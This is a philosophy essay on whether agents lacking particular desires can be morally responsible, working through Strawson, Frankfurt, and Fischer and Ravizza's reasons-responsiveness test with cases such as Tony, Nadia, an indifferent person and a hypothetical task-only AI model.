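# Reasons-responsiveness and moral agency: can an agent that lacks particular desires be morally responsible?

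## What it means to ask whether an agent is morally responsible

A person is morally responsible for an act when they can properly be praised or blamed for it. Ordinary adults usually are responsible for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reports the common view that animals and very young children are not, because they lack certain capacities. Much of the philosophical work on the subject is about which capacities those are. One influential answer is the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, such as the fact that the ice is thin or that a joke would hurt somebody.

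That answer refers to reasons but not to desires. People want very different things, and a lack of interest in football does not excuse theft. But some desires seem more central to morality. Someone who cares nothing for other people may know perfectly well that a joke will hurt someone and not be moved by that. Does such a person have the capacity to act on reasons, or only part of it? The same question arises for a person who does not mind dying, and for a machine built with a single aim.

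### Responsibility and its neighbours

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a branch that falls on a car and breaks the window. The branch caused the damage, but nobody thinks it is to blame. Likewise, an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but is probably not to blame. "Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when people say that parents have a responsibility to feed their children, but that sense is not at issue here.

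Whether an agent is morally responsible does not depend on whether anyone blames it. A thief whom nobody suspects is still responsible for the theft. Similarly, people may be reluctant or eager to get angry at an unusual agent such as a machine, but neither reaction shows whether the anger would be fitting.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent, roughly, as a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The paper contrasts moral agents with toddlers, who are agents because they do things on purpose, but not moral agents because they do not yet have concepts such as wrongness. Toddlers are still owed moral concern, even though they cannot wrong anyone. It may also be possible to be a moral agent without being owed moral concern. Semler argues that a robot with no conscious experience could in principle be a moral agent,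 and a reader could accept that argument while leaving open whether anyone would owe the robot moral concern.

Being responsible is also different from behaving well. A well-trained dog deserves no moral credit for never biting, while a careful swindler is responsible for every signature he forges. Calling an agent responsible is therefore not praise, and an agent that isn't responsible may still be dangerous. This distinction is easy to miss when an agent lacks certain desires. An agent without concern for others will often behave badly, but this doesn't by itself show that it can't be responsible for the wrong it does.

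### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers disagree about whether "responsible" names one thing or several. The modern debate began as an argument between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf objected that some theories only trace a bad act to the agent's values, which seemed to her a superficial kind of judgment. Watson replied that this is a serious form of moral appraisal, since it shows what the person stands for, and called it attributability. But he agreed that responsibility involves more, because people also make demands of one another and respond harshly when others ignore them. He called this accountability. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, says a person is accountable for an act if it would be fair to sanction them for it. Someone who grew up in circumstances that made it overwhelmingly hard to develop respect for others may do something cruel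 that fully expresses his values. Watson's distinction allows that the act is attributable to him and that it might still be unfair to sanction him fully.

David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and later covered all three senses of responsibility in his book *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert (2016) explains in a review of the book that, in Shoemaker's scheme, each sense has its own object, emotions and requirement that an agent must meet.

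| Sense | What it assesses | Fitting responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Commitments or cares that the act expresses |
| Answerability | Judgment | Approval, disapproval | The ability to weigh reasons for the act against reasons for refraining |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | The ability to take others' point of view as a source of reasons, or to feel with them |

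On this scheme, an agent can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Shoemaker holds that psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty, because the cruelty is theirs, but are not fitting targets of the anger that goes with accountability. In that anger, we demand that the wrongdoer appreciate what he has done, which a psychopath cannot do. Conversely, an adult with a mild intellectual disability might be accountable despite being a poor judge of moral questions in general, because he can still feel the significance of having hurt someone.

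Angela Smith (2012) replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She discusses two of his examples. In the first, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them and has dropped hints for years, and she is privately disappointed. In the second, George has been having affairs, and Martha attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks the examples involve two kinds of responsibility, while Smith thinks they involve the same kind but offences of different gravity. To support her view, she imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Martha is now holding George to account, but nothing about George has changed, so Smith concludes that the kind of responsibility he bears cannot have changed either.

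Smith's variation seriously weakens any argument that starts from Martha's reactions. It is less of a problem for the later version of Shoemaker's view, in which each sense of responsibility requires the agent to have different abilities. Keeping the three senses apart when judging hard cases also does little harm, because if Smith is right, we will reach the same verdict under each.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility that matters most when an agent lacks particular desires. Attributability is often easy to establish. A man with no concern for anyone shows what he is like when he walks past an injured child, but it is much harder to say whether resentment toward him is fitting. From here on, "responsible" without qualification means accountable, that is, a fitting target of blame, resentment or gratitude. This definition leaves out Shoemaker's empathy requirement because including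 it would decide the case of the unfeeling person without argument.

### Resentment and the reasons for withholding it

The idea that responsibility has to do with fitting resentment comes from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Much of the older debate had concerned determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Strawson turned instead to what people feel when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt will make me properly resentful. Likewise, I feel grateful to someone who meant to help me, but hardly at all to someone whose plans happened to do me good. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, along with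 indignation on behalf of other people and guilt about oneself. They rest on a demand that others show some degree of goodwill or regard.

Strawson then distinguished two kinds of plea that lead people to drop their resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "he slipped" show only that the injury did not express ill will, and the agent remains an ordinary member of the moral community. "He's only a child" means that the demand for goodwill does not apply to the agent, either temporarily or permanently. Watson later called the first kind excuses and the second exemptions. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward an exempt agent, and they manage, treat or train him. They may fight him or even negotiate with him, but they cannot really quarrel with him.

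The plea "he doesn't care about anybody" fails as an excuse, because indifference is one of the things people resent. Yet if the man is incapable of anything except indifference, the same plea begins to sound like a claim to exemption, and Strawson does exempt people who wholly lack a moral sense. So the same fact about an agent's desires can be a reason to blame him and a reason to give up on blaming him. Strawson, who admits to working in "crude dichotomies", does not say how to tell which way it counts in a given case.

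Strawson's critics, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, worry that if being responsible only means being someone a community resents, then no community could be wrong about whom it resents. A common remedy is to keep Strawson's account of what responsibility involves and add an independent account of the capacities that make an agent a fitting target of resentment.

### How the act came about

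One old candidate for that capacity is the ability to do otherwise, and ordinary practice supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. If we learn that a bully or a neurological disorder forced him to do it, blame seems out of place. On this view, a missing desire might look like a strong excuse, since a person who could not want to do the right thing could hardly have done it.

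Defenders of free will in the early twentieth century softened the requirement by proposing that "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the standard sort of counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so the analysis wrongly implies that she could have. The analysis fails when an agent can't do something because she can't want to do it, which makes it close to useless for agents who lack a desire.

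Harry Frankfurt responded by denying that moral responsibility requires alternatives. In the central case of *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt 1969), a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis, brain tampering or whatever else it takes to make Jones decide and act as Black wishes. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

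Frankfurt argues that Black's presence made the act unavoidable but did nothing to produce it. Without Black, everything would have happened the same way, for the same reasons. Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

Critics of the example ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then determinism holds in the story, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones may still be able to decide otherwise. Later writers have built more elaborate cases to avoid this problem, and Frankfurt said his main point was that making an act unavoidable differs from bringing it about. That distinction survives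 the objection fairly well, and it is the point relevant to missing desires. If Danielle chose the black puppy because it licked her hand, her inability to want the other one played no part in her choice.

Many philosophers have therefore tried to explain responsibility in terms of the process that actually leads to the act. The best-known account is based on guidance control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's term for acting from a process that is one's own and responds to reasons. Frankfurt's later theory is a rival that focuses on whether people want to have the desires that move them.

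### What it is to lack a desire

Philosophers of action mostly define a desire by what it does, whereas in everyday speech a desire is something one feels, such as a craving. Semler adopts an account on which a desire is the state that works together with belief to produce action, and no particular feeling has to come with it. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she need not feel anything about the marker. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the wanting.

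From here on, "desire" means a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels anything. A stronger disposition can override it, so an agent who does nothing to help may still have had some desire to help. A desire is basic if the agent wants something for its own sake, and when philosophers say that an agent lacks a desire, they usually mean a basic one. Thea's desire for the marker is not basic, because she wants it as a means to something else. If a woman takes her heart pills only because her children need her, her desire to stay alive is not basic either.

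An agent can lack a single basic desire, such as the desire for self-preservation or for other people's approval. It can lack all concern for others, which includes many different desires for other people's good. Or it can have no desires at all. Four imaginary agents cover these possibilities. Suppose each of them notices a loose handrail on a public staircase and tells nobody, and a stranger falls.

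The indifferent person knows the moral rules. She can say that one ought to report the handrail and can predict who will be upset if she doesn't. She desires money and comfort, among other things, but has no desire for anyone else's good. Reporting the rail would take five minutes and bring her nothing. The desires she lacks are the ones that would ordinarily have prompted her to report it, so their absence largely explains why she doesn't.

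If the person with no wish to survive fails to report the rail, the missing desire probably isn't the reason. He is otherwise an ordinary person who loves his friends, keeps his promises and feels guilty when he lets people down. He will take the stairs without touching the rail, but if he doesn't report it, he was probably in a hurry. The missing desire could matter in one way, since a man who is not afraid of falling might be slow to notice that a fall is dangerous for somebody else.

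An agent with no desires at all is a limiting case, and it is doubtful whether such a thing could still count as an agent. It has beliefs, possibly including the belief that it ought to report the rail. But if a desire is whatever disposes an agent to bring something about, then nothing disposes this agent to act, unless a belief can do so on its own, and its silence might not be something it did.

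The task-only assistant is an AI system whose one basic desire is to finish assigned work within its rules. Because desire is defined by function, this description does not imply that the system feels anything. It has no basic concern for others and no basic desire to survive or win approval, but it may want other things as means. For example, it may want to keep running until the job is done, or to warn a stranger if a rule requires warnings, so it could appear considerate. Its makers never gave it the other basic desires, so it differs from a person who had the will to live and lost it after an illness. Whether it reports the handrail depends on the task and on what the rules cover.

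## Fischer and Ravizza's test: recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) offers a test for whether an agent had the control over an act that responsibility requires. Fischer calls this guidance control, and illustrates it in *Precis of My Way* (2010) with two cases of a driver turning right. In the first, the car works normally and he could have turned left. In the second, the steering is broken without his knowledge, and the car would have veered right in just the same way if he had tried to steer it anywhere else. Because he only tries to turn right, the fault has no effect. He has guidance control in both cases because he guides the car to the right, which he would not be doing if a sneeze had jerked the wheel. In the first case he also has what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to make the car go another way.

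Fischer thinks that guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires. He admits that the car example does not prove this, since the driver with the broken steering could still have decided to turn left and tried to. In Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black, Jones lacks even those options, yet he still seems to be in control of what he does. Responsibility also has a separate knowledge condition, but all four of the imaginary agents on the staircase have noticed the loose handrail, so the doubts about them mainly concern control.

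### The definitions

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the theory clause by clause. Slightly simplified, the definitions are these:

- An agent has *guidance control* of an act if and only if the act comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
- A mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive* if and only if it is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.
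- A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if and only if there are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These scenarios must also form an understandable pattern.
- A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if and only if there is at least one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise for that reason.

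Fischer says that by "mechanism" he means little more than the way the act came about. The word "own" rules out cases such as secret brain stimulation, where the agent's reasoning may respond to reasons but belong, in some sense, to somebody else. A sufficient reason is one strong enough to justify doing something else.

To apply the definitions, we identify the mechanism that produced the act and keep it the same while imagining the agent facing different reasons. We then ask which of those reasons the agent would recognise and whether the agent would ever act on one. In Jones's case, the mechanism was ordinary deliberation. If Black had stepped in with hypnosis or a potion, a different mechanism would have produced the act, so scenarios in which Black steps in don't count. We therefore imagine that Black is absent and that Jones learns, say, that the act would ruin a friend. If Jones would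 see that as a reason to refrain, and would refrain, his deliberation responds to reasons.

In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006), the imaginary scenarios matter only because they help to specify a disposition of the process that actually took place, so using them does not imply that Jones could have done otherwise. Similarly, salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if no water can ever reach it, and calling it soluble describes the salt as it is now.

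### Between too much and too little

Fischer and Ravizza (1998) call their standard moderate because it lies between two others that they rejected. In the chapter that introduces it, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they argue that strong responsiveness requires too much of an agent and weak responsiveness too little.

A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one, and would choose and act accordingly. Hardly any wrongdoer could meet that standard. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Thomas, who has promised to pick up a friend at the airport. He knows that he is obliged to go, but he stays at home because a favourite film is on television and he doesn't feel like going. His mechanism is not strongly responsive, because he recognised a sufficient reason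 to go and did not act on it. A theory that required strong responsiveness for responsibility would have to excuse him, along with everyone else who acts wrongly from weakness of will.

Weak responsiveness requires only that the agent would do otherwise for some possible reason. Fischer and Ravizza had proposed this standard in earlier work, and Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, objected that it was not enough for responsibility. The one reason may be absurd. Michael McKenna discusses Edwina, who sees only one reason to help the toeless Edward, which is that he is wearing a Yankees baseball cap. Edwina is weakly responsive, since the cap makes a difference to what she does, but she seems too out of touch with what matters to be a fit target of blame. Her pattern would be just as perverse if she also responded to other reasons of this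 sort, such as a Beatles song or a smell of garlic.

Whiteley thought restricting which reasons count could repair the standard. Fischer and Ravizza instead divided responsiveness into recognising reasons and acting on them, and required a pattern in how the agent recognises reasons.

### Three people buy a concert ticket

The book's best-known example is about the price of a ticket. In Todd and Tognazzini's version, someone buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If it had cost $5 million, the buyer would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, but at $6 million the same buyer would have seen no such reason. Anyone who understands why $5 million is too much should understand that $6 million is too, so it is doubtful that the buyer understood why $5 million was too much.

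An example with three buyers and a longer list of prices shows how an agent can meet one part of the test without meeting another. Ruth, Otto and Colin each pay $50 for a ticket. They have modest incomes, and for each of them a price of $250 or more is a sufficient reason not to buy. Suppose that each could somehow sign for the ticket even at the highest prices, and that their deliberation works the same way at every price.

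| Price | Sufficient reason not to buy? | Ruth | Otto | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (actual) | No | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| $100 | No | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| $250 | Yes | Sees it, buys anyway | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $1,000 | Yes | Sees it, refuses | Doesn't see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $5,000 | Yes | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, buys anyway |
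| $100,000 | Yes | Sees it, refuses | Doesn't see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $5 million | Yes | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $6 million | Yes | Sees it, refuses | Doesn't see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |

Ruth's pattern is easy to understand. She knows the ticket is too expensive above a certain price, and she still knows it as the price rises. She gives in to temptation at $250, but she needs to act on a reason in only one scenario and she does so in five. These scenarios don't settle her case, though, because none of the prices is a moral reason. It also matters whether she would see a reason not to buy if, for instance, the $50 belonged to her flatmate, or she had promised to spend the evening with a sick friend. If she would, and if her recognition of such reasons also follows an understandable pattern, then her mechanism is moderately responsive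 and she is responsible for buying the ticket. She can be responsible even though the purchase is innocent, since Fischer and Ravizza (2000) point out in *Replies* that a person can be responsible for a morally neutral act and that being responsible does not entail being blameworthy.

Otto acts on every reason he recognises, so he is reactive. He fails the test because he recognises the reasons at $250, $5,000 and $5 million but misses them at the prices in between and above. Unless some explanation makes sense of this pattern, he is not responsible, even for buying the ticket at $50. Paying $50 for a concert is sensible, but the test concerns the process that led him to pay, and that process does not consistently take account of what money is worth.

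According to Todd and Tognazzini, Otto need not actually explain his choices to pass the test, but he must be disposed to explain them if asked. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who looks at the whole pattern of choices. In a passage that Coates and Swenson quote from the book, the pattern has to be understandable to someone "who understands the agent's values and beliefs". If Otto believes that the orchestra always refunds certain prices, his choices begin to make sense. McKenna instead describes the interviewer as an idealised, sane and reasonable person who checks that the agent is in touch with reality. Otto's explanation might pass the first check and fail the second if his belief about refunds came from a hallucinated voice. Fischer and Ravizza do not give an exact cut-off. They say that everyone makes some mistakes and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement.

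Colin sees every reason that Ruth sees and more than Otto does, but his judgement about the price never affects what he does. The table doesn't quite prove that he fails the test, because weak reactivity requires only one possible scenario in which he acts on a reason not to buy the ticket. He might not buy it if the concert hall were on fire, for example. If so, he passes. If he would buy the ticket whatever reason he had not to, he has no reactivity and is not responsible.

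### Why the test asks less of action than of recognition

Ruth has to recognise reasons in an orderly way, but would pass even if she acted on only one of them. Coates and Swenson use the case of Marcia to show how little the test requires when it comes to acting on reasons. Like Thomas, Marcia has broken a promise to pick up a friend, but she is depressed and was having trouble getting off the couch. Coates and Swenson take her mechanism to be her depressed practical reasoning, and they hold the depression fixed in every scenario. Marcia recognises that she ought to have gone to the airport. She also says that she has been failing all her friends lately, so her recognition extends to similar cases. She would plausibly have got up if a credible caller had offered her $1 million to leave the apartment for an hour, or if she had smelled smoke and realised that the building was on fire. One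 such scenario is enough for her to pass the test.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. On this view, turning a judgement into action is a general ability. If Marcia would get up for $1 million, she has that ability and could have used it to keep her promise to her friend, even though the money may seem to have little to do with the promise. Recognition is different, because someone can see one reason and miss a very similar one, as in the ticket example. A single success is therefore weak evidence that someone can recognise other reasons, and we need to look at a range of cases.

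The weaker requirement also fits the way people blame each other. We ordinarily blame someone like Thomas because he knew what he should do and didn't do it. If responsibility required regularly acting on the reasons one sees, he would escape blame if he failed to act on them often enough.

The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is weaker than it may sound. Fischer explains that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular case. This difficulty can affect how much blame is appropriate, even if it doesn't affect whether the agent is responsible. Many critics still reject the claim, and Fischer has said that he could give it up without losing the main features of the theory. He is open to a stronger condition with "spheres of responsiveness", on which reactions in the outer spheres would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility,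 but he leaves it to others to say where the borders lie. Something would have to replace the claim, because without it there is no obvious reason to infer what Marcia could have done for her friend from what she would do for $1 million.

### Telling one mechanism from another

Every step of the test depends on keeping the mechanism the same, so applying it requires a way to judge what counts as the same mechanism. When the philosopher Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they tell mechanisms apart, they replied that they have no worked-out theory. They rely on distinctions that seem natural and intuitive to them, try to apply these consistently, and invite readers to check whether they have succeeded. For instance, they think it fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which somebody has directly implanted crucial inputs. The agent need not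 know everything about how the mechanism works or where its inputs came from.

This is good enough for Jones, because making up one's own mind is clearly different from having Black tamper with one's brain. It is less helpful for Marcia. If her mechanism is practical reasoning in general, we may imagine her on a good day, when she would have driven to the airport without hesitation. If it is depressed practical reasoning, only something like a fire or a fortune would move her. If it is the kind of reasoning that keeps her on the couch whatever happens, then by definition nothing would move her. The last description is clearly illegitimate, since it builds the result into the mechanism. But the theory has no rule for how much detail to include, and with enough freedom to choose the description, one could make almost any agent pass or fail. McKenna has suggested that the standards for counting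 mechanisms as the same might come from the way morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will, but in 2005 this was still work in progress.

To test an agent who lacks a desire, we have to decide whether the lack is part of her mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza's own practice suggests that it is. When they discuss Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have implanted a violent urge, they leave the urge in place as they ask what else she might have done. Coates and Swenson do the same with Marcia's depression. By analogy, we should leave the indifferent person's indifference in place and vary only the reasons she faces. If we instead described her mechanism just as practical reasoning, we might imagine her with a normal concern for other people, find that she would have reported the handrail, and conclude that she is responsible. That can't be right,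 because a missing desire could then never affect the result.

However, deliberation sometimes gives people new desires, as when someone thinks hard about what a fall would be like for an old man and begins to care whether he falls. If the indifferent person's own reasoning could change her in this way, her mechanism would seem to have changed her in response to a reason, and this should count in her favour. The change should not count in her favour if a surgeon would have to give her the concern.

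### What the definitions say about desires

The definitions of receptivity and reactivity don't mention any particular desire or emotion. An agent doesn't have to want other people to do well, to want to go on living, or to mind what others think. The philosopher Alfred Mele asked Fischer and Ravizza whether an isolated community of beings without emotions could be responsible, given that they might still desire one another's welfare and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza replied that the answer may depend on the concept of responsibility. One concept concerns resentment and gratitude, and another concerns only whether an agent is a fit subject for moral judgements. On either concept, the agent must see itself as a fair target of the relevant response. Mele's beings could be receptive and reactive to reasons, so the difficulty for them comes from this separate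 requirement, which is part of ownership.

Fischer also wants the theory to stay neutral about reasons. He writes that depending on a particular view of what reasons are, or of what we have reason to do, would count against a theory of responsibility. This neutrality makes the theory acceptable to philosophers who disagree about much else, but it also means that the definitions do not specify whose reasons count as sufficient. Internalism is the view that an agent has a reason only if it connects with something the agent already cares about. If internalism is true, the danger to a stranger might give the indifferent person no reason to report the handrail, and so nothing to recognise. On the rival view that moral reasons hold for everyone, she has a reason to report it, which she may or may not recognise. The definitions can therefore produce different verdicts on her, depending on which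 view of reasons is assumed.

The test also requires an agent to be receptive to some moral reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza exempt certain psychopaths from responsibility because of this requirement. Their definitions do not specify how many moral reasons the agent must recognise, or of what kinds. The agent does not have to be reactive to any moral reasons, so someone who has never acted on one, and never would, can still be responsible, as long as she recognises some moral reasons and would act differently for money.

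If reactivity really is all of a piece, a missing desire could not remove an agent's ability to act on moral reasons while leaving intact the ability to act on other reasons. It would have to remove both abilities or neither. Few desires are likely to be so important that an agent without them could not act on reasons at all, so on Fischer and Ravizza's view the absence of a desire will usually matter, if at all, by affecting which reasons the agent can recognise.

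### The four agents

The indifferent person's mechanism is practical reasoning without any basic desire for other people's good. If the owner of the building had offered $500 to anyone who reported a fault, she would have reported the handrail, so she is weakly reactive. She is also good at recognising reasons that concern her own money and comfort, but it is less clear whether she recognises moral reasons. She knows the moral rules. If that amounts to recognising that the danger to a stranger is a reason, she passes the test, and she isn't excused because such a reason would never move her. But perhaps she knows only what other people count as a reason, as an atheist may know which foods a religion forbids without thinking it wrong to eat them. Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognise some moral reasons, but their definitions don't specify whether this kind of knowledge is enough.

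The person with no wish to survive is a much easier case. He would have reported the rail if a friend had asked him to, or if he had thought briefly about who might use the stairs, so he is reactive to reasons, including moral ones. He may not recognise danger to himself as much of a reason for anything, but an interviewer who knew what he valued would find that gap understandable. He therefore passes the test and is responsible for keeping quiet, unless, because he lacked fear, he did not notice the danger to other people.

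The agent with no desires at all may do well on receptivity, if recognising a reason only requires a belief. It might judge correctly at every price on the list that the ticket is too expensive. But Colin at least buys the ticket, while this agent may never do anything. If action always requires a desire, there is no scenario in which the agent does otherwise for a reason, so it isn't even weakly reactive and fails the test. If a belief can move an agent without a desire, it might pass. The definitions are compatible with both views. The doubt about whether the agent's silence is an act also affects the first step of the test, since without an act there is no mechanism to identify.

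If its rules required it to report hazards, the task-only assistant would report the rail. A rule that bears on its task can be a sufficient reason for it to do otherwise, and since the reason need not be a moral one, this is enough for weak reactivity. Its pattern of recognition may also seem quite orderly to someone who knows what it is trying to do. If no rule mentions hazards, the assistant may still represent the fact that a stranger could fall, and may even correctly classify that fact as a moral consideration if asked. As with the indifferent person, the definitions do not settle whether it thereby recognises a reason to report the rail. The assistant's case is harder in one respect, because Fischer describes the normal mechanism as ordinary human practical reasoning, and he and Ravizza do not explain how to identify a mechanism in an agent that may reason in some other way. Even if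 the assistant passes the test, it must still meet the condition of ownership, and its makers gave it its one basic desire.

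## When an agent is blind to one kind of reason

To pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, an agent has to recognise reasons in an orderly way across a range of situations, but not in every one. That allowance makes sense for ordinary mistakes, but it works less well for an agent who lacks one desire, because all of that agent's failures may involve the same kind of reason. A man with no concern for animals may recognise every reason that involves money, promises or other people, and still see nothing against leaving a dog in a hot car, because he misses the only reason that matters there, the dog's suffering.

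### Tony

Todd and Tognazzini use such a case as a counterexample to the test. Tony slaps you across the face. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but Tony can't recognise it as one in any possible scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates. He has this trouble only with you. He recognises Jessica's pain as a reason not to slap her, and in at least one scenario he refrains for that reason. So his mechanism is receptive to many reasons, including moral ones, and is weakly reactive. If the mechanism is also his own, he has guidance control and counts as responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini think this is the wrong result, because it seems unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

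Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to be understandable, so he fails the test. But the same kind of mechanism is at work when Tony slaps Jessica, so this reply would also exempt him from responsibility for that slap, even though he knows that her pain matters and that slapping her is wrong. If they instead accept the pattern as understandable, they must hold Tony responsible for a slap that he could see no reason against.

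Some people will think Tony is responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini foresee the objection that a person who acts for a vile reason is responsible even if he can't see the reasons against it, so they stipulate that Tony only wants to amuse a friend. This may not help, since hitting people to amuse a friend is also fairly vile. It also matters that his blindness has no explanation. If he had grown up believing that the pain of people like you doesn't count, he would look like an ordinary bigot, and many people would resent the slap more. A defender of the test could therefore accept that Tony is responsible. But this is hard to reconcile with a theory that bases responsibility on the capacity to recognise reasons, since Tony lacks that capacity where you are concerned.

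### Three repairs

Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to change the theory. The simplest is to treat receptivity like reactivity and say that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise any reason. Tony, as described, would then be impossible. But many critics already reject the corresponding claim about reactivity, and the claim about receptivity is even less plausible, because people seem to have blind spots. The change would also make the requirement of an understandable pattern nearly redundant, since recognising one reason would be enough.

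A more modest claim is that receptivity is "part of a piece", meaning that someone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise all reasons of that type. Suppose a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim, but says he can't see how a promise to Jill was any reason to keep it. We would think he was being stubborn about Jill, or had been mistaken or lying about Jim. The claim has some appeal, but Todd and Tognazzini, who credit the point to Randolph Clarke, show that it doesn't solve the problem. If we enlarge Tony's blind spot so that he can't see anybody's pain as a reason but recognises every other type of reason, his mechanism still seems regular enough to pass. This version of Tony is also closer to an agent with a missing desire, since a lack of concern for others would probably affect a whole class of reasons.

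Todd and Tognazzini prefer to keep the existing requirements and add another, which they call receptivity to the actual reason. In at least one possible scenario where the same mechanism operates and the same sufficient reason is present, the agent must recognise that reason. Tony meets this requirement when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Nadia is leaving an office building in a hurry and lets a heavy door swing back on the man behind her. The only sufficient reason to hold the door is that letting it go would hurt him. In 100 other imagined scenarios, the same kind of mechanism operates and she has a sufficient reason to do something other than what she feels like doing. These scenarios cover five kinds of reason, with 20 for each.

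| Kind of reason | Scenarios | Reasons Nadia recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to herself | 20 | 19 |
| Danger to herself | 20 | 19 |
| Workplace rules | 20 | 19 |
| Promises she has made | 20 | 19 |
| Other people's pain | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

Suppose Nadia acts on many of the reasons she recognises and sees promises as morally binding. She probably passes the original test. She recognises 76 reasons out of 100, some of them moral, and an interviewer who knew that she didn't care about other people would find the pattern easy to understand. If so, she is responsible for letting the door go, even though she recognises no reasons of the one kind that counted against it.

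Setting an exact pass mark wouldn't help, because Nadia's overall score is the wrong thing to look at. A pass mark of 70 makes her responsible for hurting the man, while a pass mark of 80 means she isn't responsible even for breaking a promise, although she recognises 95% of the reasons to keep her promises.

If receptivity is a single general ability, Nadia's 76 successes show that she could have recognised the other 24 reasons. She is then responsible for letting the door go, but we have to accept that she could recognise reasons of this kind and failed to do so 20 times out of 20. That is hard to believe when she misses only one reason in 20 of every other kind.

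If receptivity extends across reasons of the same kind but not from one kind to another, Nadia's record shows that she could have recognised the one promise she missed, but it gives us no grounds for thinking that she can recognise pain as a reason. She is still responsible for letting the door go, because her receptivity to the other four kinds of reason is enough to pass the test. This repair does not require her to be able to recognise the kind of reason that was actually present.

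Only the requirement that an agent be receptive to the actual reason separates the two acts. If the zero reflects a real incapacity, Nadia isn't responsible for hurting the man, but she is responsible whenever she knowingly breaks a promise.

This seems the best of the three repairs, but one problem is that it makes complete indifference a better excuse than partial indifference. If Nadia recognised other people's pain as a reason in just one scenario, she might be responsible for letting the door go, but if she recognised it in none, she would not be. She could still be responsible if she had deadened her own sympathy, because Fischer and Ravizza allow responsibility to be traced back to an earlier choice, as when someone gets drunk and then loses control. But tracing doesn't apply if she never had any sympathy.

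The repair also makes the verdict on Nadia depend on whether we describe her indifference as part of the mechanism.

### The man who would leave home only for a fire

Tony and Nadia fail to recognise certain reasons, but Alfred Mele's best-known objection to the theory concerns an agent who recognises reasons and is limited in his ability to act on them. In Mele's example, which Fischer and Ravizza retell in their reply to him, Fred has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house for ten years, despite his family's persuasion and incentives. He recently missed his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. That makes him weakly reactive. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, assuming that he is not responsible for having the phobia.

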